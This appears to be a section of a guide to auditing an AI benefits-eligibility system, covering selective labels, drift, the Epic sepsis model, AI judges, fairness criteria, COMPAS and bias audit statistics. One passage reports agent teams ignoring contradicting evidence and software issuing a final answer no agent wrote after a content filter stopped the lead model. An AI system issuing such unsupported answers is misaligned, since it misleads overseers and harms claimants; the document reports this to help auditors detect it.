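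D'Amour explains a method that Ben-Michael and colleagues worked out in 2025 to get around part of this problem. A lender randomly assigns applications to officers who see the AI's advice or to officers who don't. Because the assignment is random, both groups of applicants should contain about the same number of people who would default. If the officers with advice approve ten fewer defaulters, they must have refused about ten more. So the lender can measure whether the advice improves decisions without knowing which refused applicants would have defaulted. The method gives only a range for how well the AI would do alone, though a narrower one than a comparison with a single group of officers would give.

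Selective labels can also damage a model during training. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and predict which patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. The training data came from patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart test. Among such patients the models did well, with an AUC between 0.74 and 0.77. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person with the condition above a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Among patients whom doctors had not tested, the AUC was between 0.38 and 0.48, worse than chance.

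Their explanation is that a doctor who orders an invasive test despite a normal-looking ECG usually has another reason, such as alarming symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal ECG therefore often accompanies signs of disease that the ECG doesn't show, and the model learns to predict higher risk from it. Among untested patients, that association disappears. The size of the drop is uncertain because the researchers had to use a different outcome for untested patients (serious heart trouble within 30 days). But models trained only on kinds of heart attack that show up on an ECG kept an AUC of about 0.7, which supports the explanation.

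A benefits system could go wrong in the same way if its provider trained it on claims that fraud investigators chose to investigate. If investigators look into a tidy file only after a tip-off, many tidy files in the training data will be fraudulent, and the system may treat tidiness as suspicious.

### Deciding a sample again

The benefits office can check its refusals more easily than a lender can. A loan that was never made has no repayment record, but someone can usually still establish whether a claimant was eligible on a given day. So the office can draw a random sample of decided claims, including refused ones, and have them examined again.

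American states already do this for unemployment benefits. Under the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025), each state draws a random sample of claims every week, and independent investigators check whether it paid or refused them properly. Over a year they cover 360 or 480 payments, depending on the size of the state, and 150 refusals of each of three kinds: those about past earnings, how the person left the job, and anything else, such as not looking for work. According to NELP's *Proposed Performance Standards for Equitable Access to Unemployment Insurance* (2023), the investigators verify the facts, obtain missing information and look for new evidence that could change the decision.

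*Workers Denied*, from the National Employment Law Project (NELP), finds that between 9% and 19% of all refusals over about ten years were improper. NELP is an advocacy group for workers, but its figures come from the Labor Department. Rates vary widely by state. In 2020, 45% of New Mexico's refusals about past earnings were improper, compared with about 18% nationally. The fictional system does poorly by this measure, since 34% of its refusal recommendations are wrong, though the American figures count final decisions, not recommendations.

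The office can use a fairly small sample if it draws it from the refusals. If investigators re-examine 150 of the system's 1,280 refusals, they should find about 34% of them wrong, with a margin of error of nearly 8 points either way. That puts the wrongful refusal rate between about 3.9% and 6%. Simply counting the wrongful refusals in a random sample of all claims would take about 2,000 claims to reach similar precision, because only about 256 of them would be refusals. The 150 refusals are also enough to estimate the break-even cost ratio at between 1.4 and 2.7. The office would still have to re-examine some payments to count the wrongful ones and to check how many people are eligible in total.

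Some claims have no clear answer even with the full file, for example when the law is vague about what counts as living together. For these, an auditor can ask several caseworkers to decide each claim separately, then settle disagreements by a fixed procedure. The rate of disagreement is also worth reporting, because if two good caseworkers differ on one claim in ten, an error rate of 8% may be due as much to unclear rules as to the system.

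Experts can also estimate outcomes that a decision made impossible to observe. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies the prediction of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' outcomes can be observed. The researchers use ordinary performance measures for patients whose outcome is certain, and compare the model with expert estimates for the rest. They describe these estimates as imperfect. It makes sense to report the two sets of results separately, because a combined figure would not show how much of it rests on opinion.

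### Answers that arrive late

The office also learns some right answers without looking for them, through appeals and later wage records, but these may take months. In the meantime, it can watch for drift, a change over time in the claims or in how they relate to the right answers. To do this it uses proxy measures, which it can count now and which might change when decision quality does, such as the share of claims the system recommends refusing or its average confidence score.

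*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested how well proxies work when the true answers are delayed, using about 590,000 online card payments made over 182 days, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple, deliberately weak fraud model on the first 30 days, then treated five later 30-day periods as if the true answers had not yet arrived. The three kinds of proxy tested were changes in the model's scores, its input data and its uncertainty. The paper proposes four more, including complaint rates and how often staff overrule the model, but does not test them.

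Solozobov then damaged the data in three ways. Adding noise to some of the inputs triggered the proxies in all five periods, as did combining noisy inputs with altered answers. In the third test, Solozobov left the inputs unchanged but relabelled more and more of the fraudulent payments as legitimate, until the recorded fraud rate had fallen to 0.2%. The proxies failed to detect this in all five periods. By the end, the paper's score for how far the available evidence can be trusted was 0.008 when calculated with true answers. The score based on proxies was 0.294, the same as with undamaged data.

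That result was certain in advance, because the proxies use only the inputs and the model's output, and neither had changed. The successes are also less impressive than they look, because the noise was so strong that the measure of input change reached more than 50 times its alarm level. The proxies might have missed a subtler change. The test covered only one dataset and one weak model, and the damage was artificial.

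Still, the benefits office should expect this blind spot. If parliament changes the income rules on 1 April, the claims arriving on 2 April will look the same as before, and the system will process them with the same confidence and get many of them wrong. The proxies would not reveal these errors, so the office needs its random re-examinations even when every dashboard looks normal. Solozobov recommends checking real answers regularly and suggests that intervals under 30 days may be needed, but that figure follows largely from the model's assumption about how quickly old evidence goes stale.

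### The Epic sepsis model

Sometimes the outcomes used to check a model are available on time but measure something other than what the model is supposed to predict. A well-known example is a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, whose software more than half of American hospitals use, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

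*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, nearly one in five, but only 12% of those involved sepsis. It did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, which is what a hospital would want from it, but they made up just 7% of the sepsis cases.

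Accuracy can also be misleading. If alerts are counted as predictions, the model was right about 80% of the time. Predicting that nobody would get sepsis would have been right 93% of the time, but would have missed every patient who did.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap between Epic's figures and the researchers' to a disagreement about what to predict. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which differ between hospitals and departments, and had dated its start to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise as sepsis, and when. The researchers used a definition closer to the official one and left out alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in.

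The benefits system could have the same flaw. If the provider trained and tested it on past decisions, the "correct" answer is whatever a caseworker did. If caseworkers wrongly refused people with irregular incomes, a system that repeats their mistakes will score very well. An auditor should ask where the provider got the "correct" answers it used to calculate its 92% score.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version beat the old one at every site. At a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, though, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis.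 To catch that 60%, hospitals had to set the alert threshold at scores ranging from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

The new study only partly avoids the labelling problem. It counted sepsis only in patients for whom clinicians eventually ordered antibiotics and a culture of blood or another body fluid, so it excluded untreated cases. The alerts might also have prompted some of those orders, which would make the alerts look more accurate. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both points, and found that sepsis rates had not risen after the new model was introduced. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

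### AI judges

Re-examining decisions takes time and skilled people, so many developers now use a language model instead. At the benefits office, a second model would read each claim and the system's recommendation, then mark the recommendation right or wrong. This AI judge also makes mistakes, which distort the result in a predictable way.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge that approves 90% of correct answers and catches 70% of incorrect ones. Such a judge makes any system that is less than 75% accurate look better than it is, and any system above that look worse. Given the benefits system, it would approve 90% of the right recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones, and so report an accuracy of 0.92 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.3, or about 85%. If the auditor knows the judge's two error rates, this is easy to undo:

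true accuracy = (reported accuracy + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1)

With the reported 85.2%, the formula gives 0.552/0.6, which is 92%.

To estimate the judge's error rates, however, the auditor needs people to check some of the same cases. Suppose caseworkers check 200 random claims. If the auditor uses those claims to measure the judge, the formula of Lee and colleagues gives the corrected accuracy a margin of error of about 7 points either way, no matter how many thousands of claims the judge has marked. If the auditor ignores the judge and counts how many of the 200 the system got right, the margin is under 4 points, so using this judge makes the estimate less precise. A judge that approved 99% of correct answers and caught 90% of incorrect ones would reduce the margin to about 2 points.

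An AI judge's error rates can differ between the systems it marks, so reusing rates measured on one system can give the wrong result for another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges mark two small language models' answers to difficult exam questions. In biology, the judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. When both models' scores were corrected with the same error rates, one comparison favoured the less accurate model with high confidence. So if the benefits provider replaces its underlying model, the auditor has to measure the judge's error rates again before trusting any claim that the new model is better.

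### Mistakes in the middle of a long task

A system that only reads a form and answers can make mistakes at only a few points. Providers increasingly sell agents instead, which work through many steps, look things up and pass results to each other. For example, one agent handling a claim might read the payslips, query a wage database and write a summary, and a second agent might use that summary to recommend a decision.

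Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied where such teams of agents go wrong. They collected 95 failed runs, mostly on research questions unrelated to benefits, and had Anthropic's Claude read each one in full and record where the first error occurred. Half of these first errors appeared within the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the end, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but the response never removed the error.

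Because all of these runs had failed, the numbers don't measure how often agents notice their mistakes and recover. An AI also did the annotation, though its records mostly agreed with the human labels that existed for many of the runs. Even so, the pattern suggests checking the benefits system's full logs as well as its final answers. Suppose an agent mistakes a weekly payslip for a monthly one at the start, and the claimant's bank statement, further down the file, shows the right amount. An auditor who looks only at the recommendation learns that it was wrong, but one who reads the whole log also learns that the evidence to correct it was already there. Wang and colleagues think a separate AI judge that reads this unused evidence could catch many such errors.

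They also found a fault unrelated to reasoning. In 45% of the failed runs from one system, a content filter shut down the lead model, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. An auditor of the benefits system should check what it recommends when the model crashes halfway through a claim.

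## Definitions of fairness between groups and why they conflict

A system can have an acceptable error rate overall and still treat one group worse than another. To check for this, an auditor has to decide what should be equal between the groups. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) lists eleven criteria that researchers have proposed. Most of them are versions of four ideas, which can conflict even within a single month of benefit claims.

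### Four definitions applied to one month of claims

Demographic parity, or equal selection rates, would require the system to recommend refusal at the same rate in both groups. It fails this test because it recommends refusing 920 of 8,000 claims in group A (11.5%) and 360 of 2,000 in group B (18%). How badly it fails depends on whether the auditor compares approval or refusal rates. The approval rates are 88.5% and 82%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.93, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The ratio of the refusal rates is 11.5/18, or 0.64, well below that threshold.

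Even a perfect system would have a refusal-rate ratio of 0.5, because it would refuse exactly the ineligible claims, which are 10% of claims in A and 20% in B. If the office required an 18% refusal rate in A as well, the system would have to recommend 1,440 refusals there. Only 800 of A's claims are ineligible, so at least 640 eligible people would get a refusal recommendation.

Equal error rates require the system to make each kind of mistake equally often in both groups. The wrongful refusal rate is 5% in each. The detection rate, the share of ineligible claims that the system recommends refusing, is 70% in each (560 of 800 and 280 of 400). *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) named this requirement "equalized odds" and introduced a weaker one, "equal opportunity", which here would mean only that eligible people in both groups have the same chance of getting their money.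 The benefits system meets both.

Equal precision, or predictive parity, requires refusal recommendations to be right equally often in both groups. They are right 60.9% of the time in group A and 77.8% in group B, so the system fails this test.

Calibration within groups applies the earlier calibration check to A and B separately. If the system gives only "refuse" or "pay", the auditor can check whether claims with the same recommendation are equally likely to be ineligible in both groups. They are not for "refuse", as the precision figures show, or for "pay", where 3.4% of claims are ineligible in A and 7.3% in B.

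| Definition | Quantity compared | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Share of all claims with a refusal recommendation | 11.5% | 18% | No |
| Equal error rates | Share of eligible claims with a refusal recommendation | 5% | 5% | Yes |
| | Share of ineligible claims with a refusal recommendation | 70% | 70% | Yes |
| Equal precision | Share of refusal recommendations that are right | 60.9% | 77.8% | No |
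| Calibration within groups | Share of "pay" recommendations where the claim is ineligible | 3.4% | 7.3% | No |

### Why no provider can satisfy all of them

The provider cannot fix this by building a slightly better system, because the base rate, the share of a group's claims that are ineligible, is 10% in A and 20% in B.

Call the base rate p, the detection rate D and the precision P. A group with N claims has Np ineligible ones, and the system recommends refusing NpD of those. If a share P of its refusal recommendations is right, then there are (1 − P)/P wrongful refusals for every right one, or NpD(1 − P)/P in all. Dividing by the N(1 − p) eligible claims gives the wrongful refusal rate F:

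F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − P)/P × D

For group A this is 1/9 × 360/560 × 0.7, and for group B it is 1/4 × 80/280 × 0.7, both of which come to 5%. Because the first factor is 1/9 in one group and 1/4 in the other, at least one of P, D and F has to differ between the groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this identity to show that predictive parity and equal error rates conflict. The identity follows from counting alone, so it applies to human caseworkers as much as to software.

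The provider can only choose which quantity differs. Chouldechova describes three options, and in the benefits office they look like this:

- Keep both error rates equal and let precision differ, as the system does now.
- Give both groups 60.9% precision and 70% detection. The wrongful refusal rate in B then rises from 5% to 11.25%, which is 180 people a month instead of 80.
- Give both groups 60.9% precision and a 5% wrongful refusal rate. Detection in B then falls from 70% to 31%, and the system recommends paying about 276 of the 400 ineligible claims there instead of 120.

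She thinks the first option may be preferable, at least in some cases.

Writers often summarise the result by saying that all three quantities can match only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. For yes-or-no recommendations there is slightly more room. A system that never refused an eligible person would have 100% precision and a wrongful refusal rate of zero in both groups, and it could still miss the same 30% of ineligible claims in each. (A system that caught no ineligible claims at all would also escape the conflict, but nobody would want it.)

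*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for systems that give probabilities. Its three conditions are calibration within groups, the same average score for ineligible people in both groups, and the same average score for eligible people in both groups. Calibration requires a group's scores to add up to its number of ineligible claims. Suppose ineligible people average x and eligible people average y. Then group A needs 0.1x + 0.9y = 0.1, so y = (1 − x)/9, while group B needs 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2, so y = (1 − x)/4. Both equations hold only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means that the system scores every claim perfectly. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and there would be no conflict. The paper also proves that allowing a small tolerance in the three conditions helps only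 if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

Requiring equal selection rates creates an even starker conflict. If both groups had the same D, the same F and the same refusal rate, then 0.1D + 0.9F would equal 0.2D + 0.8F, which requires D to equal F. The system would then refuse eligible people as often as ineligible ones, so its recommendations would be useless for telling them apart. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves a general version of this result and cites earlier work showing that any two of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration conflict when base rates differ.

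Some researchers have tried to avoid the conflict by loosening the criteria. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, define a weaker version of calibration, called Spanning, that is compatible with equal error rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) questions the assumption that the system has no influence on the base rates. At the benefits office, the system could influence them. If 400 of the 1,600 eligible people in B stopped applying because they expected a refusal, B's base rate would rise from 20% to 25% without anyone's eligibility changing.

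### The COMPAS dispute

The proofs by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues grew out of the argument over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10 and does not use race as an input. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* took scores from Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and checked whether each person was charged with a new crime within two years. It counted any score above 4 as "higher risk".

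| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Not rearrested, but scored higher risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rearrested, but scored low risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Higher-risk scores that proved right | 63% | 59% |
| Low-risk scores that proved right | 65% | 71% |

ProPublica relied on the second and third rows. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a higher-risk score. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, relied on the fourth row, where the tool does about equally well for both groups. Other researchers defended the tool by showing that its scores were calibrated for both groups. Vadlamani and colleagues give an example in which a single auditing tool confirms both sides' claims.

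Chouldechova's identity explains how both could be right. The base rates were 51% and 39% and precision was similar, so the error rates had to differ. To equalise precision and lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to that for white defendants, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested, instead of 28%.

That makes the gap in false positive rates unavoidable for a tool with equal precision, but the gap can still do harm. Chouldechova shows that if a high score brings a harsher penalty, the average difference in penalty between the groups, among people who do not reoffend, is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a high-risk score meant a year in jail instead of release, Black defendants who were never rearrested would spend about two and a half months longer in jail, on average, than white defendants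 who were never rearrested. Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a false high-risk score were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants, compared with 2.6 times before the adjustment.

When ProPublica's reporters counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a false high-risk rating. ProPublica's main analysis used a lower cutoff, which some critics thought was too low.

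### The case for equal error rates

The moral argument behind ProPublica's measure has four steps when applied to the benefits office:

1. An eligible claimant has done nothing to justify a refusal.
2. Two eligible claimants are therefore alike in the respect that matters, and should run the same risk of refusal whichever group they belong to.
3. A group's wrongful refusal rate measures that risk.
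4. So a gap between the groups' wrongful refusal rates is unfair.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, rejects the third step. He imagines a teacher who grades papers A or B in two class sections, and 20% of the Bs in each section are wrong. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, two of them wrongly, and 20 in section 2, four of them wrongly. So 10% of the students who deserve an A in section 1 get a B (2 of 20), compared with 40% in section 2 (4 of 10). Filbert, a student in section 2 with an undeserved B, complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that the teacher would have graded the same paper the same way in section 1, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been there. Long argues that if nobody has reason to prefer the other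 group, nobody has a complaint about the gap, and the gap is not unfair.

The reply works for Filbert. But if the teacher ignores the sections, the rates can differ just because good papers in section 2 look more like B papers than good papers in section 1 do. That is bad luck in a classroom, but among benefit claimants it may have a cause, such as eligible people in one group more often working for cash and having no payslips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a version of this objection by Grant, who uses the term "evidentiary unfairness" for the problem that disadvantaged people who would repay a loan often lack the features that would show it. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) also gives formal support to the idea that people could reasonably want to switch groups. It finds conditions under which equal error rates are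 equivalent to "envy freeness", which usually means that nobody would prefer the treatment someone else gets.

Long's other argument concerns what equal error rates would require. With calibrated scores, they require a lower threshold for the group with the lower base rate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with base rates of 50% and 30%, where the threshold for the lower-risk group has to drop to a probability of 0.30 to match the false positive rates. Long then imagines a city that uses COMPAS scores to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would make it harder for Black defendants to get the money than for white defendants with the same risk. This seems a good reason not to treat equal error rates as a universal rule, but a weaker reason not to use them where a false positive does serious harm. Long accepts that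 a high false positive rate can damage a whole community, and that this could justify a higher threshold for that group.

### The case for equal precision and calibration

Defenders of calibration argue that the office cannot see who is eligible, so it has to act on the evidence, and the evidence should count equally against everyone. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants, and a judge who doesn't know this detains everyone with an 8. The chance that detention was a mistake is then 20% for each white defendant and 40% for each Black defendant. Long points out that this has the same effect as openly using a lower risk threshold for Black defendants, which almost everyone would call discrimination.

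Hedden's coin example supports calibration more than equal precision. Hedden imagines people who each hold a biased coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, and who are assigned at random to two rooms. The fair prediction for each person is the number on the label. In one room, 12 people have coins marked 0.75 and 8 have coins marked 0.125. In the other, 10 have coins marked 0.6 and 10 have coins marked 0.4. Half the coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal. Predicting heads for every coin above 0.5 gives a precision of 75% in the first room and 60% in the second, with false positive rates of 30% and 40%. These gaps arise because the second room's coins are closer to 0.5 and so harder to predict, even though nobody has treated either room unfairly.

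A precision gap like the one at the benefits office therefore doesn't prove unequal treatment. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that with one threshold for everyone, both precision and the false positive rate rise with a group's base rate. The benefits system doesn't fit this pattern, because B has a higher base rate than A but the same wrongful refusal rate. If the system's scores are calibrated and equally informative in both groups, it must be refusing people in A at lower probabilities of ineligibility than people in B. An auditor should ask the provider whether it adjusted the thresholds by group.

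Calibration has critics too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hu argues that a score calibrated for men and women, or for two ethnic groups, will not be calibrated for every other group people belong to unless it is perfectly accurate. So the claim that a score "means the same thing" for everyone is too strong. Others object that we can learn little about race from Hedden's example of randomly assigned rooms, because nobody's room has affected their income, schooling or treatment by the police. Hedden accepts this difference but replies that one fair case that violates the other criteria is enough to show they are not necessary for fairness.

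### Where the base rates come from

Both arguments rely on recorded outcomes, which may be biased. COMPAS predicts rearrest, but judges care about whether a defendant will commit another crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, a score can be calibrated for arrests in both groups and still exaggerate the danger from that group.

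The same could happen at the benefits office. Suppose the caseworkers who supplied the reference answers treated missing payslips as proof of ineligibility, but only in group B, and so recorded 200 eligible people as ineligible. B's true base rate is then 10%, the same as A's. If the system recommended refusing 70% of those 200, as it did with the other claims recorded as ineligible, 140 of the 280 refusals counted as correct were wrong. The true wrongful refusal rate in B is 220 of 1,800, or 12.2%, and the true precision is 39%. The system therefore treated B much worse than A by both measures, although the recorded answers showed it treating B as well by one and better by the other.

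Adjusting the data until the groups look alike does not solve the problem. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to equalise base rates. The usual measures then showed parity, but a gap of about 10 percentage points remained when the researchers used data from an audit study, an experiment that typically compares how employers respond to matched applicants.

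Even when its records are accurate, a model can carry forward the effects of past discrimination. Black Americans have, on average, less wealth and income than white Americans, partly because of past discrimination, so a calibrated loan model will refuse Black applicants more often, even if nobody gives it their race. Some philosophers say that a lender who acts on such a prediction compounds the original injustice, and that this is a reason not to do so, though other reasons can outweigh it. Better data would not help, because the data are already correct. Hedden argues that society can often do more by changing something other than the prediction, such as the tax code, or by using different thresholds for different groups. If many of B's ineligible claims come from people who misunderstood the income rules, a clearer form might help them more than any change to the system.

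### Choosing a definition for the benefits office

The choice of fairness definition depends largely on what happens to the people the system flags. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads only to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that doctors compare with a single threshold. Refusing a benefit resembles detention more than screening, because the mistake falls on someone who was entitled to better. Equal wrongful refusal rates are therefore a sensible main criterion for the office, and the system meets it if the records are reliable.

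The precision gap still matters, because it is the reason that the break-even cost ratio is lower in A than in B.

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, suggests comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives between groups and treating a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, but not as proof. The system makes 360 wrongful refusals and 240 wrongful payments in group A, a ratio of 1.5, and 80 wrongful refusals and 120 wrongful payments in group B, a ratio of 0.67. Each error rate is the same in both groups, so the ratios differ only because the base rates do, and Hellman is right not to treat the difference as proof.

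### Individuals and overlapping groups

All these criteria compare averages, so a system can satisfy any of them while treating two nearly identical people differently. Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires similar people to get similar predictions, but it is hard to decide who counts as similar. If one claimant has a steady wage and another earns the same amount from irregular shifts, someone has to judge whether the irregularity is relevant, and that judgement may settle much of the dispute about fairness between the groups.

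Group averages can also hide unfairness to people who belong to two groups at once. Suppose the 1,600 eligible claimants in B include 400 disabled women, 400 disabled men, 400 non-disabled women and 400 non-disabled men. The system wrongly refuses 38 disabled women, 38 non-disabled men and 2 people in each of the other groups. The wrongful refusal rate is 5% for women, men, disabled people and non-disabled people, but 9.5% for disabled women and 0.5% for disabled men.

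An auditor can't solve this by checking every combination of traits. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 groups, so 10,000 claims in a month would average about ten per group. With a wrongful refusal rate of 5%, most of those groups would show no wrongful refusals, whether or not the system treated them fairly. The auditor has to decide beforehand which combinations matter and collect enough claims from each.

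## How bias audits are done and what they have found

After choosing a definition of fairness, an auditor has to measure it on real cases. This means picking the decision to examine, finding out which group each person belongs to, computing each group's rates, testing whether any gap is larger than chance would produce, and looking for its cause. Mistakes in the first two steps are the most dangerous because every later calculation depends on those steps.

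### Choosing the decision

The benefits system recommends refusing 5% of eligible people in both groups, but caseworkers make the final decisions, which may differ. Suppose caseworkers overturn half of the wrongful refusals in group A and none in group B, perhaps because A's claimants phone the office more often. The office then wrongly refuses 2.5% of eligible people in A and 5% in B. An auditor who checked only the recommendations would miss this gap. Counting wrongful refusals in both the recommendations and the final decisions shows whether the software or the office caused the difference.

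For hiring tools that score applicants, New York City's bias audit rules have the auditor compare how often each group scores above the median. If 1,000 people apply and the employer interviews the top 50, the audit compares the share of each group that ranks in the top 500. Those shares could be equal even if one group got nearly all the interviews.

### Missing and guessed group labels

The simplest way to learn someone's group is to ask, but many people don't answer. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 hiring-tool audits that employers and vendors had published under the New York law. In 83% of them, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more people than it was recorded for.

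An auditor can leave these people out, which is safe only if they fare about as well as those who answered. Gerchick and colleagues instead work out how far the missing people could change the result. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s succeeded, and x applicants have no label, the group's true success rate lies between

s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

The lower end is the result if all the unlabelled people belong to the group and failed, and the upper end is the result if they belong to it and succeeded.

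The benefits system recommends paying 1,640 of B's 2,000 claimants, which gives the impact ratio of 0.93. Suppose another 500 claimants left the question about their group blank. B's payment rate could then be anywhere from 65.6% (1,640 of 2,500) to 85.6% (2,140 of 2,500), and the impact ratio anywhere from 0.74 to 0.97, so the auditor could no longer be certain that the ratio is above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the extremes are unlikely. In the hiring audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on the extreme assumption, but only 28% if the unlabelled applicants were distributed among the groups like the labelled ones.

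Software can also guess a person's ethnic group, for example from their surname and address. Random mistakes in the guesses make a gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose the system wrongly refused 5% of the 7,200 eligible people in A and 15% of the 1,600 in B, and the software mislabelled 5% of A and 20% of B. The people labelled B would be 1,280 from B and 360 from A. Their wrongful refusal rate would be 12.8%, compared with 5.4% for those labelled A, so the audit would show a gap of about 7 points instead of 10.

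The guesses can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose the software's only mistake is to label as A the 320 people in B whose surnames are common in A. If the benefits system's decisions also depend on surnames, it might wrongly refuse these 320 people at A's rate of 5% and the other 1,280 at 17.5%. The true rate in B is still 15%, but the audit would report 17.5%.

New York City bans inferred demographic labels, according to its official guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023). An employer with too little data may use "test data" instead, and the city sets no requirements for it. Gerchick and colleagues found audits whose applicant scores came from a random number generator, which shows nothing about the tool. Asking people for their demographic information is better than inferring it or using test data, and EU law now lets the benefits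 office use sensitive data for this purpose under certain conditions.

### Is the gap larger than chance?

Even if the office knew the right answer for every claim in the month, the 5% would be partly luck, because next month's claims will be different. The usual margin of error for a rate r among n people is

1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

In group B, r is 0.05 and n is 1,600, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.0475/1,600), or about 1.1 percentage points.

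| Eligible claimants | Wrongly refused | Margin of error | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: 7,200 | 360 | 0.5 points | 4.5% to 5.5% |
| Group B: 1,600 | 80 | 1.1 points | 3.9% to 6.1% |
| A subgroup of 100 | 5 | 4.3 points | 0.7% to 9.3% |

(The formula is crude for five cases in 100. An exact calculation gives 1.6% to 11.3%.)

A gap between A and B would have to exceed about 1.2 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the system wrongly refused 10% of the subgroup of 100, twice the overall rate, a standard test would miss the difference more than half of the time. After a year with 100 eligible claimants a month from this subgroup, the margin of error for its rate would fall to 1.2 points, provided that nobody had changed the system in the meantime.

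In practice the auditor knows the right answers only for a sample of claims. A random sample of 2,000 claims contains about 320 eligible people from B, so the margin of error for B is 2.4 points. Drawing 1,000 claims from each group instead would reduce that margin to 1.5 points but slightly widen the margin for A.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent. If the system misreads the payslips of one large employer, 40 wrongful refusals may have a single cause, and the true margin is then wider than the formula gives. The auditor also has to correct for the number of groups compared, as with the calibration checks.

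### The four-fifths rule

American employers mostly rely on a simpler test, the four-fifths rule, which requires no statistical testing and which a rejected applicant can understand. Federal agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", though the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal discrimination law at work, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

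The four-fifths rule does not account for sample size. The rules published with New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) include a worked example of an audit with 2,571 applicants. Employers selected 7 of the 17 Native American women, or 41.2%, compared with 52.2% of white men, the group with the highest selection rate. The impact ratio is 0.789, below four-fifths. Selecting one more of these women would have raised it to 0.90. Chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time.

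In the same example, employers selected 43.6% of 390 Black applicants and 51.7% of 797 white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.84, which passes the rule, but chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The example makes six comparisons by race, and this gap falls just short of statistical significance after the simplest correction for multiple comparisons. Even so, the evidence for it is stronger than for the gap the rule flags.

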